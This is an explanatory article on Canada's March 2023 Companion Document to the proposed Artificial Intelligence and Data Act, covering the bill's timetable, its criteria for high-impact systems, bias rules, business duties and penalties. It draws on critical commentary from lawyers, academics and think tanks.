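# Canada's Companion Document to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (March 2023)

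## What was the Companion Document, and what timetable did it set?

The Companion Document to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act is an explanatory paper published on 13 March 2023 by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a federal department. It describes how ISED meant to apply the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a proposed law on artificial intelligence in the private sector that was then before Parliament as Part 3 of Bill C-27. The bill gave little detail. It placed its main duties on those responsible for "high-impact" AI systems without defining the term, and the paper explained how later rules might fill the gap. The bill died in January 2025 without being passed, so the plan was never carried out. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, keeps an unofficial copy of the full text as *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion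 document)*, but lists it under June 2022, the date of the bill.

### Bill C-27 and its third statute

The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced Bill C-27 in the House of Commons on 16 June 2022. Its short title was the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, after ten principles for the digital economy that ISED had unveiled in 2019. The bill had four parts, according to the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022). Part 1 was a Consumer Privacy Protection Act, which would have replaced the privacy rules that had governed Canadian businesses since 2000. Part 2 would have created a tribunal that could impose penalties under the new privacy law. Part 3 was AIDA, and Part 4 dealt with the bill's entry into force.

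The government had first introduced the privacy and tribunal statutes in November 2020 as Bill C-11, which died when Parliament dissolved for an election in August 2021. AIDA was not part of that bill, and Scassa (2023) writes in *Regulating AI in Canada* that it surprised many because the government had held no public consultation on it. The Prime Minister's written instructions to the minister in December 2021 had mentioned AI only in connection with technical standards, international coordination and support for research and innovation.

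AIDA itself was short, at 41 sections. It would have applied to AI systems in international and interprovincial trade, but not to federal government institutions. A business responsible for an AI system would have had to determine whether the system was high-impact and, if so, identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or "biased output". Biased output meant output that, without justification, treats people worse on a ground of discrimination prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act.

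### From bill to law to regulations

A Canadian government bill usually starts in the House of Commons with first reading, its formal introduction. At second reading, members of Parliament (MPs) debate and vote on the bill's principle. A committee then hears witnesses, goes through the text and proposes amendments. The whole House considers the committee's version at the report stage and takes a final vote at third reading. The Senate, the appointed upper house, puts the bill through a similar sequence. The bill becomes an Act with Royal Assent, the Governor General's formal approval on the monarch's behalf.

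Charland and colleagues note that AIDA would have come into force on a day or days fixed by order of the Governor in Council, which in practice means the federal cabinet. The tribunal statute in the same bill had no such clause, so it would have taken effect at Royal Assent.

An Act can also authorise cabinet or a minister to make regulations, which are detailed rules that bind like the Act but need no new vote in Parliament. Most regulatory statutes rely partly on regulations, but Scassa was struck by how much AIDA left to them. Cabinet would have decided which systems counted as high-impact, how a business should test its own system against the criteria, what measures it should take against harm, what kind of harm it had to report and who was qualified to audit it. Cabinet would also have designed the system of fines, while the minister would have set the details of record-keeping and public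 disclosure.

MPs therefore had to judge a set of duties without knowing who would bear them. In the debate of 7 March 2023, six days before ISED published its paper, one member complained that the minister would write the rules, enforce them, investigate breaches and impose the fines without returning to Parliament, acting as "judge, jury and executioner" (House of Commons, 2023). This overstated the minister's role a little, because cabinet as a whole would define "high-impact". The member for Rosemont—La Petite-Patrie, a Montreal district with many AI firms, had met people in the field who feared that the government was moving too hastily and might adopt rules incompatible with those of the United States and the European Union.

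Thompson (2023), in *Canadian government releases companion document to proposed AI law*, a client note from the law firm Dentons, described organisations struggling to understand whether AIDA would affect them. *Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, from the law firm Gowling WLG, attributed much of the uncertainty to the fact that both the systems covered and the measures required would be specified later.

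### Two audiences

In *AIDA companion document overview and questions*, a critical commentary, the Canadian lawyer Sookman (2023) thought the paper was deliberately released before further debate in the House to calm MPs and members of the public who saw AIDA as only "a shell of a bill". He called it an "information and marketing document" and thought it left the fundamental criticisms unanswered. ISED itself wrote that the paper was meant to reassure Canadians, build understanding of the proposed law and support Parliament's consideration of the bill.

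The Companion Document had to reassure two groups that wanted different things. ISED promised a public worried about harm that the risks of AI would not "fall through the cracks" of consumer protection and human rights law. It also acknowledged that many researchers, developers and investors feared that regulation would be inflexible or would unfairly stigmatise their field. It offered them an "agile" approach, in which the government would develop and re-evaluate rules on a regular cycle with the people affected, and said that the Act was not meant "to entrap good faith actors or to chill innovation".

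ISED reported that nearly two-thirds of respondents believed AI could harm society, and that 71% believed it could be trusted if public authorities regulated it. Both figures come from ISED's *Learning Together for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the report of a working group that the government's Advisory Council on AI had set up to study public awareness. The Companion Document presents them as if the same people had answered both questions, but they had not.

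The first figure comes from an online survey of 1,222 adults that the polling company Nanos Research ran in November 2020. The respondents came from a standing panel of volunteers rather than a random sample, so no margin of error can be given. The figure is also slightly off. The full survey report, ISED's *Views of Canadians on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), shows that 25.3% agreed and 43.8% somewhat agreed that AI has the potential to cause harm to society, for a total of 69%, somewhat more than two-thirds. The same respondents were hopeful on the whole, with 47% expecting AI to have a very positive effect on Canada within five years and 7% expecting a very negative one.

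The 71% figure comes from people who volunteered for online workshops for the general public in the spring of 2021 and had just spent hours discussing the ethics of invented cases. The 19 workshops drew 437 people, including 149 secondary-school students who met separately and are not counted in the 71%. The public participants were more likely than other Canadians to have a university education. They also agreed to a narrower statement than the one ISED reported: that AI can be trusted if public authorities regulate it to an extent appropriate to the risk of the application. That statement arguably fits AIDA's design, which imposes heavier duties for riskier systems, better than ISED's shortened version does. But the figure is weak evidence of what Canadians in general thought in March 2023, and both sets of answers predate ChatGPT.

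The paper offered assurances but had no legal force. It was neither part of the bill nor a draft regulation, and nobody could have gone to court over a departure from it. ISED could not have guaranteed its contents, because cabinet would have made the most important regulations and Parliament could still have amended the bill. ISED worded the paper with matching caution, listing factors that would be "among" those it considered and "examples" of measures that "could" apply.

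### The case for a new law

ISED began from the observation that Canada already had "robust legal frameworks" covering many uses of AI. The privacy statute, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, limited what businesses could do with personal information, and the first part of Bill C-27 would have modernised it. ISED also listed the Criminal Code, the Canadian Human Rights Act and its provincial counterparts, the Bank Act, and three statutes on the safety of goods: the Motor Vehicle Safety Act, the Food and Drugs Act and the Canada Consumer Product Safety Act. Some regulators had begun to adapt. Health Canada had issued guiding principles for medical devices that use machine learning, and the federal supervisor of banks and insurers was revising its guidelines on the risks of relying on models.

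ISED named three gaps, the first of which concerns discrimination. People who suffer discrimination can complain to a human rights commission, but those harmed by a biased AI system may never learn of the bias. Elsewhere in the paper, ISED mentioned a large multinational company whose résumé-screening system discriminated against women. A rejected applicant in such a case sees the rejection but not how the system scored the other candidates. A law that relies on complaints will miss such cases. AIDA would instead have required businesses to look for bias before releasing a system.

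The second gap was in coverage, because businesses use AI throughout the economy and many sensitive uses fall outside any sectoral regulator's remit. Health Canada regulates medical devices, for example, but there is no equivalent regulator for hiring tools. The third gap was the need for minimum standards, and for more coordination and expertise, to protect people consistently wherever they encountered AI systems.

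The first two gaps are reasons for duties that apply across sectors and before harm occurs, which is roughly what AIDA proposed. The third is a reason for better coordination, which a government could pursue by strengthening existing regulators without a general AI statute. The privacy part of Bill C-27 would also have narrowed the first gap somewhat by including a right to an explanation of decisions made by automated systems.

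ISED also argued that Canadian firms would need rules at home that were compatible with those of the markets they sold into. The European Union had published a draft AI Act in 2021, the United Kingdom had published a proposal for regulating AI, and the United States had issued a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

### Twenty-four months from Royal Assent

Most of AIDA's duties could not work without regulations, which would set, for example, the criteria businesses had to test their systems against. ISED therefore planned a four-stage interval between Royal Assent and the law taking effect.

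| Stage | Length | Months since Royal Assent at its end |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation on what the regulations should contain | 6 months | 6 |
| Drafting of the regulations | 12 months | 18 |
| Consultation on the draft | 3 months | 21 |
| Entry into force of the first regulations | 3 months | 24 |

ISED concluded from this that at least two years would pass between Royal Assent and the start of the new law, and that AIDA would come into force "no sooner than 2025". It gave no date for Royal Assent, but for the law to start in 2025, the bill would have needed Royal Assent by the end of 2023.

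That timetable was optimistic even in March 2023. Nine months after its introduction, the bill had not finished second reading in the House of Commons, the first of the two houses. Thompson pointed out four days after the Companion Document was published that the 2025 date assumed the bill would pass in 2023, which was "increasingly looking unlikely". The House completed second reading on 24 April, but Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), the official record of the bill's progress, dates the committee's first meeting on it to 26 September 2023. The bill was still in committee at the end of the year.

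The two-year interval was a statement of intention. AIDA did not require cabinet to wait 24 months or to spend six of them consulting, and its clause on entry into force would have let cabinet start the law earlier, later or in stages. A business that planned around 2025 was relying on the government's stated plan and on there being little to enforce until the regulations existed.

ISED described the usual Canadian procedure for the later stages. The government would first publish the draft regulations in Part 1 of the *Canada Gazette*, its official journal, so that anyone could comment on the actual text. It would then revise the draft and publish the final version in Part 2. The paper's timetable allows three months for consultation on the draft, but its closing section gives 60 days. Perhaps the longer period included time to read the comments, but ISED did not explain the difference.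 If the consultation took 60 days and nothing filled the remaining month, the whole process would have taken about 23 months, just under the two years that ISED presented as a minimum.

The first and longer consultation would have come before there was any draft to read. ISED promised to make it "broad and inclusive", with industry, academia, civil society and Canadian communities taking part, and expected it to cover:

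- the types of systems that should count as high-impact;
- the standards and certifications that AI systems should meet;
- priorities in developing and enforcing the regulations, including a scheme of administrative monetary penalties, which are fines that a regulator imposes directly without a criminal trial;
- the work of the AI and Data Commissioner, a proposed official who would have helped the minister to administer the Act;
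- the creation of an advisory committee.

*A Roadmap for AI Regulation in Canada*, a bulletin from the law firm Fasken published in the same weeks, observed that much of the core of AIDA "has yet to be written" and that the consultations could therefore have an important influence on AI in Canada. MPs and businesses had been asking about the first item on the list since June 2022. On ISED's timetable, they would have seen a draft answer about eighteen months after the bill became law.

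## Which AI systems would have been regulated?

The bill defined a high-impact system as one that met "the criteria for a high-impact system that are established in regulations", but in March 2023 those regulations did not yet exist. ISED's Companion Document described what cabinet might consider when writing them.

The law's scope would have depended almost entirely on the term "high-impact", because its two other conditions would have excluded little. The first was that the system be an AI system, defined as technology that works at least partly autonomously, uses machine learning "or another technique" to process data related to human activities, and produces content, decisions, recommendations or predictions. Sookman thought this definition broad enough to include ordinary cruise control. The second was that the business trade across a provincial or national border. Scassa took this to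 depend on whether the business operates for profit and has customers outside its home province.

### The seven factors

The text in AGORA lists seven "key factors" for deciding whether a system is high-impact:

1. Evidence of risk to health, safety or human rights. ISED would have looked at unintended consequences as well as the intended purpose, so a developer could not have escaped by pointing to a harmless aim.
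2. The severity of the potential harm.
3. The scale of use.
4. The nature of any harm that has already happened.
5. Whether people can reasonably opt out, in practice and in law. A job applicant, for example, can seldom choose how an employer sorts résumés.
6. Imbalances of economic or social circumstances, and the age of the people affected. A system used on children or on people with little bargaining power would call for more concern.
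7. How adequately another law already regulates the risks. Good coverage elsewhere would count against treating the system as high-impact.

ISED gave the seven factors no weights or thresholds, and did not say whether one factor could be decisive or how many had to indicate a high impact. This makes some systems hard to classify. *Comments to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee* (2024), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wanted Parliament to start over, gives the example of a conversational search engine. Millions of people may use it, which suggests a high impact, but most of its mistakes are minor and its users can switch to alternatives. ITIF feared that Canada would impose heavy duties on such a product when the European Union, whose test was "high risk", would not. The seven factors are not specific enough to settle whether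 Canada would have done so.

The factors partly address an earlier complaint. The bill's definition of harm had no minimum, and Sookman warned that AIDA could cover a robot vacuum cleaner that might knock over a flower pot. A regulator that weighed severity would exclude the vacuum cleaner, but the bill did not require cabinet to consider severity or any of the other factors.

### Four classes of interest

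ISED also described four kinds of system that were "of interest to the Government in terms of their potential impacts". It did not say that these systems would be high-impact, though most readers took them as the likely candidates.

Screening systems make decisions, recommendations or predictions about access to employment or services such as credit. ISED was concerned that they could discriminate and cause economic harm, particularly to women and other historically marginalised groups. Biometric systems use data about the body to identify people, for example at a distance, or to infer their characteristics, psychology or behaviour. ISED saw risks to mental health and autonomy in these systems.

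The third class covers systems that can influence human behaviour at scale. ISED's example was software that recommends online content, which it said could affect behaviour, expression and emotion widely enough to damage psychological and physical health. The fourth covers systems critical to health and safety, such as those that drive vehicles or decide which patients to treat first. These systems often act on sensor data, and their errors can injure people directly. ISED added that they too may be biased.

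The fourth class is hard to reconcile with the seventh factor. As Sookman pointed out, federal or provincial law already regulates vehicles and health care, and the privacy part of Bill C-27 could have dealt with biometrics. The seventh factor counts against including these systems unless those laws are inadequate. ISED needed to explain any gaps in them, but it did not do so system by system.

Some accounts also list deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of people, as a class. Sookman's summary lists them fourth and leaves out health and safety systems. ISED's text mentions deepfakes earlier, as one of three examples of past harm that had eroded public trust, along with the biased résumé-screening system and an analysis that found bias in well-known facial recognition systems. ISED did not list deepfake generators as a separate class, but one might still have qualified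 as high-impact under the seven factors.

ITIF disputed all three examples, which matters because past harm is one of the factors. It said the résumé system was an Amazon experiment that recruiters never used to evaluate applicants, and that the company ended it in 2017 after its developers noticed the bias. If so, ISED was wrong to describe it as a system "used" to shortlist candidates, although the case still shows how such bias arises. ITIF also said the facial recognition study had instead tested whether software could tell a person's gender from a photograph. It accepted that deepfakes cause harm but doubted that the Act would help, since anyone can run the openly available code. It preferred to extend the criminal law on intimate images.

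### Research and open-source models

Much AI development starts from models that researchers publish for others to use. ISED wrote that research and the development of methodologies were not in themselves regulated activities. It also reasoned that a model is only one component of an AI system, which generally also needs data and training for a particular task. Distributing open-source software would therefore not have triggered the duties attached to "making available for use". Those duties would have applied to a person who released a fully functioning high-impact system, even for free.

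ISED illustrated the rule with an example involving a university researcher and two firms. The researcher publishes a model and would have had no duties under AIDA, because the activity is not commercial and the model alone is not a complete system. Firm A trains the model on its own data, turns it into a high-impact system and puts it on the market. Firm B buys the system and runs it. Each firm would have had duties for its own stage.

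This exemption partly addressed Sookman's worry about the hobbyists, academics and students who write open-source software and have no compliance department. But it was ISED's reading of the bill. As ITIF noted, the bill's text did not contain it, whereas the EU's act expressly excluded systems developed solely for scientific research.

Models are also hard to distinguish from systems in generative AI. ISED had in mind a model that somebody else must still train before it does anything useful. But a language model released fully trained can answer questions as soon as someone loads it into a standard program, so it could count as either a "model alone" or a working system with a small part missing. ISED's example does not show which applies, because Firm A does substantial training of its own.

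### Harm, biased output and the credit example

Those responsible for a high-impact system would have had to address the risks of harm and biased output. The bill limited harm to physical or psychological injury, property damage and economic loss suffered by an individual. It defined biased output as output that "adversely differentiates, directly or indirectly and without justification" on grounds prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act, which include race, religion, age, sex, sexual orientation and disability. The bill made an exception for output whose purpose and effect are to reduce a disadvantage linked to those grounds, so a programme to recruit more disabled workers would not have counted as biased.

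The words "without justification" matter because ISED wrote that a difference in treatment could be justified if real-world factors bearing on the decision made it "unavoidable". It gave the example of credit. Income often correlates with race and gender, but it also affects whether a borrower can repay. A lender that considers income will therefore tend to refuse some groups more often than others, even if it never looks at race or gender.

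Suppose a lender approves everyone above a certain income, and 60% of men who apply meet the requirement but only 50% of women. On ISED's account, this 10-point gap could be justified because it reflects a difference in incomes. The lender then switches to an AI system that also analyses shopping habits. It now approves 65% of men and 40% of women, although the applicants' incomes have not changed and the women repay as reliably as the men. Income cannot explain why the gap has grown to 25 points. The most likely explanation is that shopping habits reveal gender and the system is treating gender as a sign of creditworthiness.

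ISED said that a system must not use proxies for race or gender as indicators of creditworthiness, amplify the underlying correlation, or produce unfair results for specific individuals on a prohibited ground. For example, a system might lower a high-income woman's score because women with similar profiles usually earn less. Denying her credit for that reason would be unjustified even if the lender's overall approval rates looked acceptable.

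"Unavoidable" is a stricter word than "relevant". Income is relevant to a loan, but a lender might predict repayment equally well from an applicant's record of paying bills, with a smaller gap between groups. ISED did not say whether the lender would then have to use that record instead. It also gave no measure of amplification, so a business could not tell how large an increase was too large.

Kim and Thomasen (2023), in *Submission to The Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on Bill C-27*, a brief for the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund, argued that the bill did not explicitly cover discrimination through proxies such as postal codes or social networks. ISED read the word "indirectly" in the bill as covering them. That is a natural reading, and a court might well have adopted it, but an explicit reference to proxies would have removed the doubt.

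Kim and Thomasen also pointed out that poverty is not a prohibited ground. In the credit example, an applicant refused only for being poor has no claim of bias, even if many other systems refuse them for the same reason. Kim and Thomasen proposed extending the definition to any ground that leads to greater inequality and marginalisation. This would have protected more people but made income-based lending much harder to defend.

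### Leaving the definition to cabinet

Sookman compared AIDA to a new income tax law that left the government to decide later who pays tax, what counts as income and which deductions are allowed. He argued that nobody would accept such a law, even with an "Income Tax Companion Document" to explain its general aims, yet MPs were being asked to accept the equivalent for AI. He objected on democratic grounds, arguing that elected members should debate the hard choices in public and that a short comment period on draft regulations is a poor substitute. He did not claim that the approach was necessarily unconstitutional, since Canadian courts allow Parliament to delegate broadly.

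ISED gave three reasons for using regulations. They could precisely identify the systems that needed regulating, be compatible with foreign frameworks such as the EU's AI Act, and be updated as the technology advanced. The last reason is the most persuasive because the bill predated ChatGPT by five months, and a fixed list written in June 2022 might soon have needed revision.

In *Planned Obsolescence*, a report from a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, Liauw and Krishnamurthy (2023) argued that the second reason favoured defining high-impact systems in the Act itself. The EU's draft identified its high-risk systems in the legislation and its annexes, so a definition in the Canadian statute would have made the two laws easier to align. They thought ISED had chosen sensible factors and wanted Parliament to put them in the Act, because a small business would otherwise have to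 consult the Act, the regulations and the Companion Document to find out whether the law applied to it.

Their proposal shows the weakness in ISED's case. All three reasons support leaving the detailed list to regulations, but none requires an Act with no criteria. Parliament could have put the seven factors in the Act and let cabinet apply them to new systems. The Canada Consumer Product Safety Act already worked in a similar way, and it is closer to AIDA than income tax law is. As Sookman noted, it defines a "danger to human health or safety" in the statute and leaves the details for particular products to more than 35 regulations.

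Scassa disputed the idea that moving rules out of a statute makes regulation agile. The term comes from software development, where teams release something, see how it works and adjust it. An agile regulator experiments, measures the results and learns from them, for instance by letting firms test products under supervision. It can do this even under a detailed statute. AIDA did not give this task to an established regulator and, in Scassa's view, only changed who wrote the rules. ISED promised to evaluate and revise its regulations on a regular cycle, which is closer to what Scassa meant, but it made that promise in the Companion Document, not in the bill.

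Scassa also saw a risk that the regulations would never appear. Parliament passed an anti-spam law in 2010 that would let private parties sue, but twelve years later the regulations needed for that right still did not exist. The same delay under AIDA would have left its main duties without effect. The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) later conceded much of the critics' point by proposing to list classes of high-impact systems in the bill itself.

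### Government uses and harms to groups

Besides federal government institutions, the bill excluded any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the Minister of National Defence or the heads of Canada's two main intelligence agencies. Cabinet could have added to this list. Scassa noted that the exclusion went far beyond national security. It would have covered a defence department's recruitment software, for example, whereas the EU's draft exempted systems used exclusively for military purposes.

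Tessono, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights*, saw no legal or constitutional reason to exempt federal institutions. They noted that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force, had unlawfully used Clearview AI's facial recognition. Kim and Thomasen added the case of two Somali refugees who lost their status after the government produced photographs that appeared to match them with Kenyan citizens. The refugees alleged that the border agency had found the matches with Clearview, and the government would not say how it had obtained them. In 2022 the Federal Court held that the decision to revoke their status was unreasonable.

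A Directive on Automated Decision-Making had applied to many federal institutions since 2019. Tessono and colleagues objected that the directive gave individuals no recourse. Liauw and Krishnamurthy objected that it had not stopped the police from using Clearview and that a later government could easily withdraw it.

AIDA might have covered part of the gap through suppliers. On Scassa's reading, a company that sold a hiring system to both a bank and an ordinary federal department would have had duties as its developer in both cases. The bank would also have had duties when it used the system, but the department would not, and AIDA would not have applied at all to a system that the department built for itself. Parliament cannot regulate the internal operations of provincial governments, but that limit does not explain the federal exclusion, and ISED's paper offered no other defence of it.

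Every part of the bill's definition of harm refers to "an individual". Scassa thought this hid the damage biased systems do to whole communities, such as continued poverty and alienation, which is hard to measure and to trace to one person's loss. The government's own directive, by contrast, requires officials to consider the rights, health and economic interests of communities.

Under the heading "How does the AIDA protect Canadians from collective harms?", ISED acknowledged that AI could harm historically marginalised communities on a large scale, and said businesses would have to assess and mitigate the risk of bias in advance. It also said that harm spread across a group would count as more severe. This is a fair answer for discrimination, because a business could detect bias before any individual complained. For example, it could find that a facial recognition system often misidentifies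 Black women by comparing error rates between groups.

The answer does not cover collective harms that involve no prohibited ground of discrimination. *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work—or a do-over* (Hemmadi, 2023) reports that critics named the displacement of workers, damage to democracy and the climate effects of computing. A recommendation system that spread false claims before an election could qualify as high-impact under one of ISED's own classes, which covers systems that influence behaviour at scale. But if nobody suffered injury or financial loss and the system treated all groups alike, its operator would have no harm or biased output to mitigate.

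Kim and Thomasen proposed adding "identifiable group" to the definition of harm. They also wanted some duties to apply to every AI system, because developers often fail to foresee where their products will do damage and would have had a reason to describe them as low-impact. Thomasen told the Industry committee that the Companion Document suggested the drafters knew AI's harms fell unequally (testimony available on openparliament.ca). The bill's definitions did not fully reflect this, and ISED's planned consultations could not have corrected them. Cabinet could have decided by regulation which systems were high-impact, but only Parliament could have widened the definition of harm or brought federal institutions under the Act.

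## What would businesses have had to do, and who would have enforced it?

The Government of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act 2022, Part 3 ("Artificial Intelligence and Data Act")* (2022) would have required those responsible for a high-impact system to assess and mitigate its risks, monitor whether people followed the mitigation measures and whether the measures worked, keep records, and notify the minister of "material harm". Those who released or ran the system would also have had to publish a plain-language description of it. The bill set out these duties in only a few lines and left the details to regulations, so businesses looked to the Companion Document for some idea of what compliance might involve.

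Two duties would have applied to more than high-impact systems. Everyone responsible for an AI system would have had to assess whether it was high-impact and record the reasons. *The AIDA companion document*, an article by the Canadian law firm BLG, pointed out that the company selling a system and the company running it would each have had to make this assessment, and that it was unclear what would happen if they disagreed. Businesses that used anonymised data to build or run AI systems would also have needed measures for anonymising and managing that data, a duty that the Companion Document does not discuss.

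### The principles behind the duties

ISED named the principles that would guide the regulations. Human oversight means that the people running a system can supervise it meaningfully, so designers must make it as interpretable as the context requires. Monitoring supports that oversight by measuring and assessing the system and its output. Transparency means telling the public enough to understand what the system can do, where it fails and whom it might affect. Fairness and equity require builders to anticipate discriminatory outcomes and act against them. Safety requires them to look in advance for harms, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Accountability means having internal governance and documenting policies and measures. Validity means that a system performs consistently with its objectives, and robustness means that it stays stable in varied circumstances.

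McCarthy Tétrault's *One Step Closer to AI Regulations in Canada* (2023), a law firm's commentary, found the list of principles similar to other statements of responsible AI, including one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. ISED did not say what a business should do when the principles conflict, for example when the model that performs most consistently is also the hardest for its operators to interpret.

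### Duties at each stage

ISED divided an AI system's life cycle into four regulated activities and gave sample measures for each. A company planning to sell software that ranks job applicants would begin with design, which covers the choice of objectives, data, methods and models. The sample measures for design were assessing the risks, deciding whether AI is appropriate, addressing biases that the choice of data might introduce, and deciding how interpretable the system needs to be. The company would have to ask, for instance, whether an employer's past hiring decisions are a fair guide to who deserves an interview.

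Development covers processing the data, training and adjusting the system, and testing it. For this stage, ISED suggested documenting the datasets and models, evaluating the system and retraining it if necessary, building in ways for people to oversee it, and writing down its appropriate uses and limitations. The company would have had to meet the design and development requirements before releasing the system.

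A company makes a system available for use when it deploys a fully functional version, whether by selling it, offering it through an online interface or publishing it for anyone to run. The company would keep proof that it had met the earlier requirements, give users documentation on the datasets, limitations and appropriate uses, and assess the risks of how it releases the system. The release method matters because a developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, whereas it can shut down an online interface.

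An employer that runs the software manages its operations, which includes starting and stopping the system, controlling access to its output and changing its settings. ISED's sample measures for this activity were to log and monitor the output, ensure adequate human oversight and intervene when necessary.

ISED said that developing methodologies was not in itself a regulated activity, yet its description of system development includes "developing and modifying methodologies". Presumably this work would have been regulated only when done for a particular commercial system. The bill also regulated processing or supplying data about human activities for use in AI, which was not among the four activities ISED listed. A data broker that did only this would not have been "responsible" for the resulting system. It would have had duties on anonymised data and record-keeping but none on bias.

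Everyone responsible for a high-impact system, from designer to operator, would have had to notify the minister "as soon as feasible" if its use caused material harm or was likely to. The bill left cabinet to define "material", as Charland and colleagues noted. It also defined harm separately from biased output, so a company that discovered its system was discriminating might not have had to report it unless the discrimination also caused someone material injury or loss.

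### General-purpose systems

ISED briefly discussed general-purpose systems that generate text, audio or video. It reasoned that end users have little influence over how these systems work, so developers would need to document and address the risks of bias and harmful content. This follows from the paper's broader rule that a business's monitoring duties should be proportionate to its influence over the risk. A developer with no practical way to monitor a system after release would have had different duties from the company running it.

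ISED's four classes of interest do not include general-purpose systems. But the passage about them comes in its account of duties on high-impact systems, and McCarthy Tétrault took this as a sign that some generative AI might count as high-impact. Europe was also undecided. In November 2022 the Council of the European Union had proposed extending some high-risk duties to general-purpose AI, and large technology companies were lobbying for an exemption.

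The duty would have been difficult to carry out in full. Under ISED's first sample measure, a designer would assess the risks of using AI "in the context", and a text generator can be used in many contexts. Its developer can test whether it produces slurs or dangerous instructions, but not how fairly it will rank applicants for an employer the developer doesn't know about. That employer would have had duties as the system's operator, and perhaps also as a developer if it retrained the system for hiring. ISED did not say how much a customer would have to adapt a system to count as a developer.

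### The researcher, Firm A and Firm B

The example of the university researcher and two firms also shows how ISED would have divided responsibility. ISED did not say what the system does, so suppose it ranks job applicants.

The researcher would have had no obligations under AIDA, but it is less clear whether a company that published the model would have had any. McCarthy Tétrault asked whether Meta, which had released its Llama language model, would also be exempt. Meta could hardly have argued that its work was not commercial, so the answer would have depended on whether Llama counted as a complete system.

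Firm A, which turns the model into a product, would have had to meet the requirements for developing the system and making it available: testing it, ensuring that measures for safe and fair operation were in place, and giving buyers documentation. If it didn't meet them, it could have faced penalties. If it released the system knowing that serious harm was likely, prosecutors could have charged it with a crime, though the bill also required that the harm occur.

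Firm B, which uses the product to hire, would have had to check that this use was appropriate given the risks and limitations Firm A had documented, monitor the system and publish a description of it. ISED wrote that if the system caused harm, Firm B would be liable only if it had not met its own obligations. For example, if Firm A hid a test showing bias against women, and Firm B monitored the system properly and acted when the bias appeared, only Firm A would be liable. If Firm A had instead warned that the system was unsuitable for certain jobs, and Firm B used it for them anyway, the liability would shift to Firm B. Both could be liable if both had failed to meet their obligations, but neither would be if both had met them, even if an applicant had suffered harm.

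Liability here means liability to the state. Thompson noted that neither AIDA nor the Companion Document mentioned a private right of action, although the privacy part of the same bill would have let individuals sue in some circumstances. A rejected applicant would have needed another law, such as human rights legislation, to get a remedy from either firm.

ISED said prosecutors could use the Criminal Code if Firm B showed reckless disregard for people's safety. They would have had to use it, because AIDA's own crime of causing serious harm applied to making a system available, not running one. Both firms would have had to notify the minister of material harm, but Firm A might never have learned of the harm because the bill did not require Firm B to tell it.

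### Education first, then orders

ISED planned to spend the first years after AIDA took effect on education, guidelines and help with voluntary compliance. It promised "ample time" before enforcement, and said it would give small and medium-sized businesses particular help and expect less of their governance procedures. McCarthy Tétrault estimated that full enforcement would not begin before 2026 or 2027.

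Thompson thought this soft approach was good news for businesses that struggle to understand new rules, but out of step with the technology and with regulation abroad. Canada had taken a similar approach to privacy, and it took more than two decades to propose meaningful change. The grace period was only a stated intention. The bill did not include it, so a minister could have used the enforcement powers as soon as the relevant sections came into force.

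The minister could have demanded a business's general records on its assessments and risk measures without giving a reason. To demand more detailed records, the minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that a high-impact system could result in harm or biased output. If the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that a business had broken the rules, the minister could have ordered an audit at the business's expense, carried out by the business itself or an independent auditor. The minister could then have ordered the business to fix any problems described in the audit report.

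The strongest order would have required a business to stop using a high-impact system or making it available. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the system created "a serious risk of imminent harm". Biased output alone would not have met this test, so the minister might have had to wait for an audit before ordering changes to a discriminatory system. The minister could have filed any of these orders in the Federal Court, which would have enforced them as its own.

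The minister could also have published information about a dangerous system without notifying the business. In ISED's text, as AGORA reproduces it, publishing contraventions is also a response to imminent harm. The bill was broader and would have let the minister publicise any breach of the regulatory duties when this served the public interest and encouraged compliance. In either case, confidential business information would have remained secret.

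### Penalties, offences and crimes

Under AIDA, violators could be punished or made to pay in three ways. The figures below are the highest maximums in the bill, which apply when prosecutors proceed by indictment, the more serious of two criminal procedures.

| | Administrative monetary penalty (AMP) | Regulatory offence | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Violations to be listed in regulations | Breaking the duties on businesses, obstructing officials or auditors, or giving them false or misleading information | Three specific misuses of data or AI systems |
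| Proof | Left to regulations | The act, beyond reasonable doubt, with a defence of due diligence | The act and the required state of mind, beyond reasonable doubt |
| Who decides | The regulator, under a procedure set by regulations | Federal prosecutors bring the case and a court decides | Federal prosecutors bring the case and a court decides |
| Maximum for a company | Left to regulations | $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater | $25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater |
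| Maximum for an individual | Left to regulations | A fine at the court's discretion | A fine at the court's discretion, prison for five years less a day, or both |

Under summary conviction, the simpler procedure, the maximum fines for companies would have fallen to $5 million or 2% of revenue for regulatory offences and $20 million or 4% of revenue for crimes. An individual could have been fined up to $50,000 for a regulatory offence. For a crime, the limits would have been a $100,000 fine and two years less a day in prison.

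The Companion Document mentions imprisonment but gives no maximum fines or prison terms. Law firms supplied the figures, sometimes imprecisely. McCarthy Tétrault described the sanctions for "violations of AIDA" as reaching $25 million or 5% of revenue, but that limit applied only to the crimes. A company with $1 billion in global revenue would have faced a fine of at most $30 million for failing to assess its system's risks and $50 million for a crime. The fixed amounts mattered more to small firms. A start-up with $2 million in revenue could in theory have been fined $10 million for a regulatory offence, although a court need not have imposed the maximum.

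Administrative monetary penalties were meant to encourage compliance, not to punish. ISED said it would use them for clear violations after other efforts had failed, and would take account of a firm's size. It would create the penalty scheme only once the industry and the rules had "sufficiently matured". Fasken observed that until then nobody could know which violations would be penalized or by how much. In the meantime, a minister facing a persistent but minor breach could have issued orders or referred the case for prosecution, but could not have imposed a modest fine.

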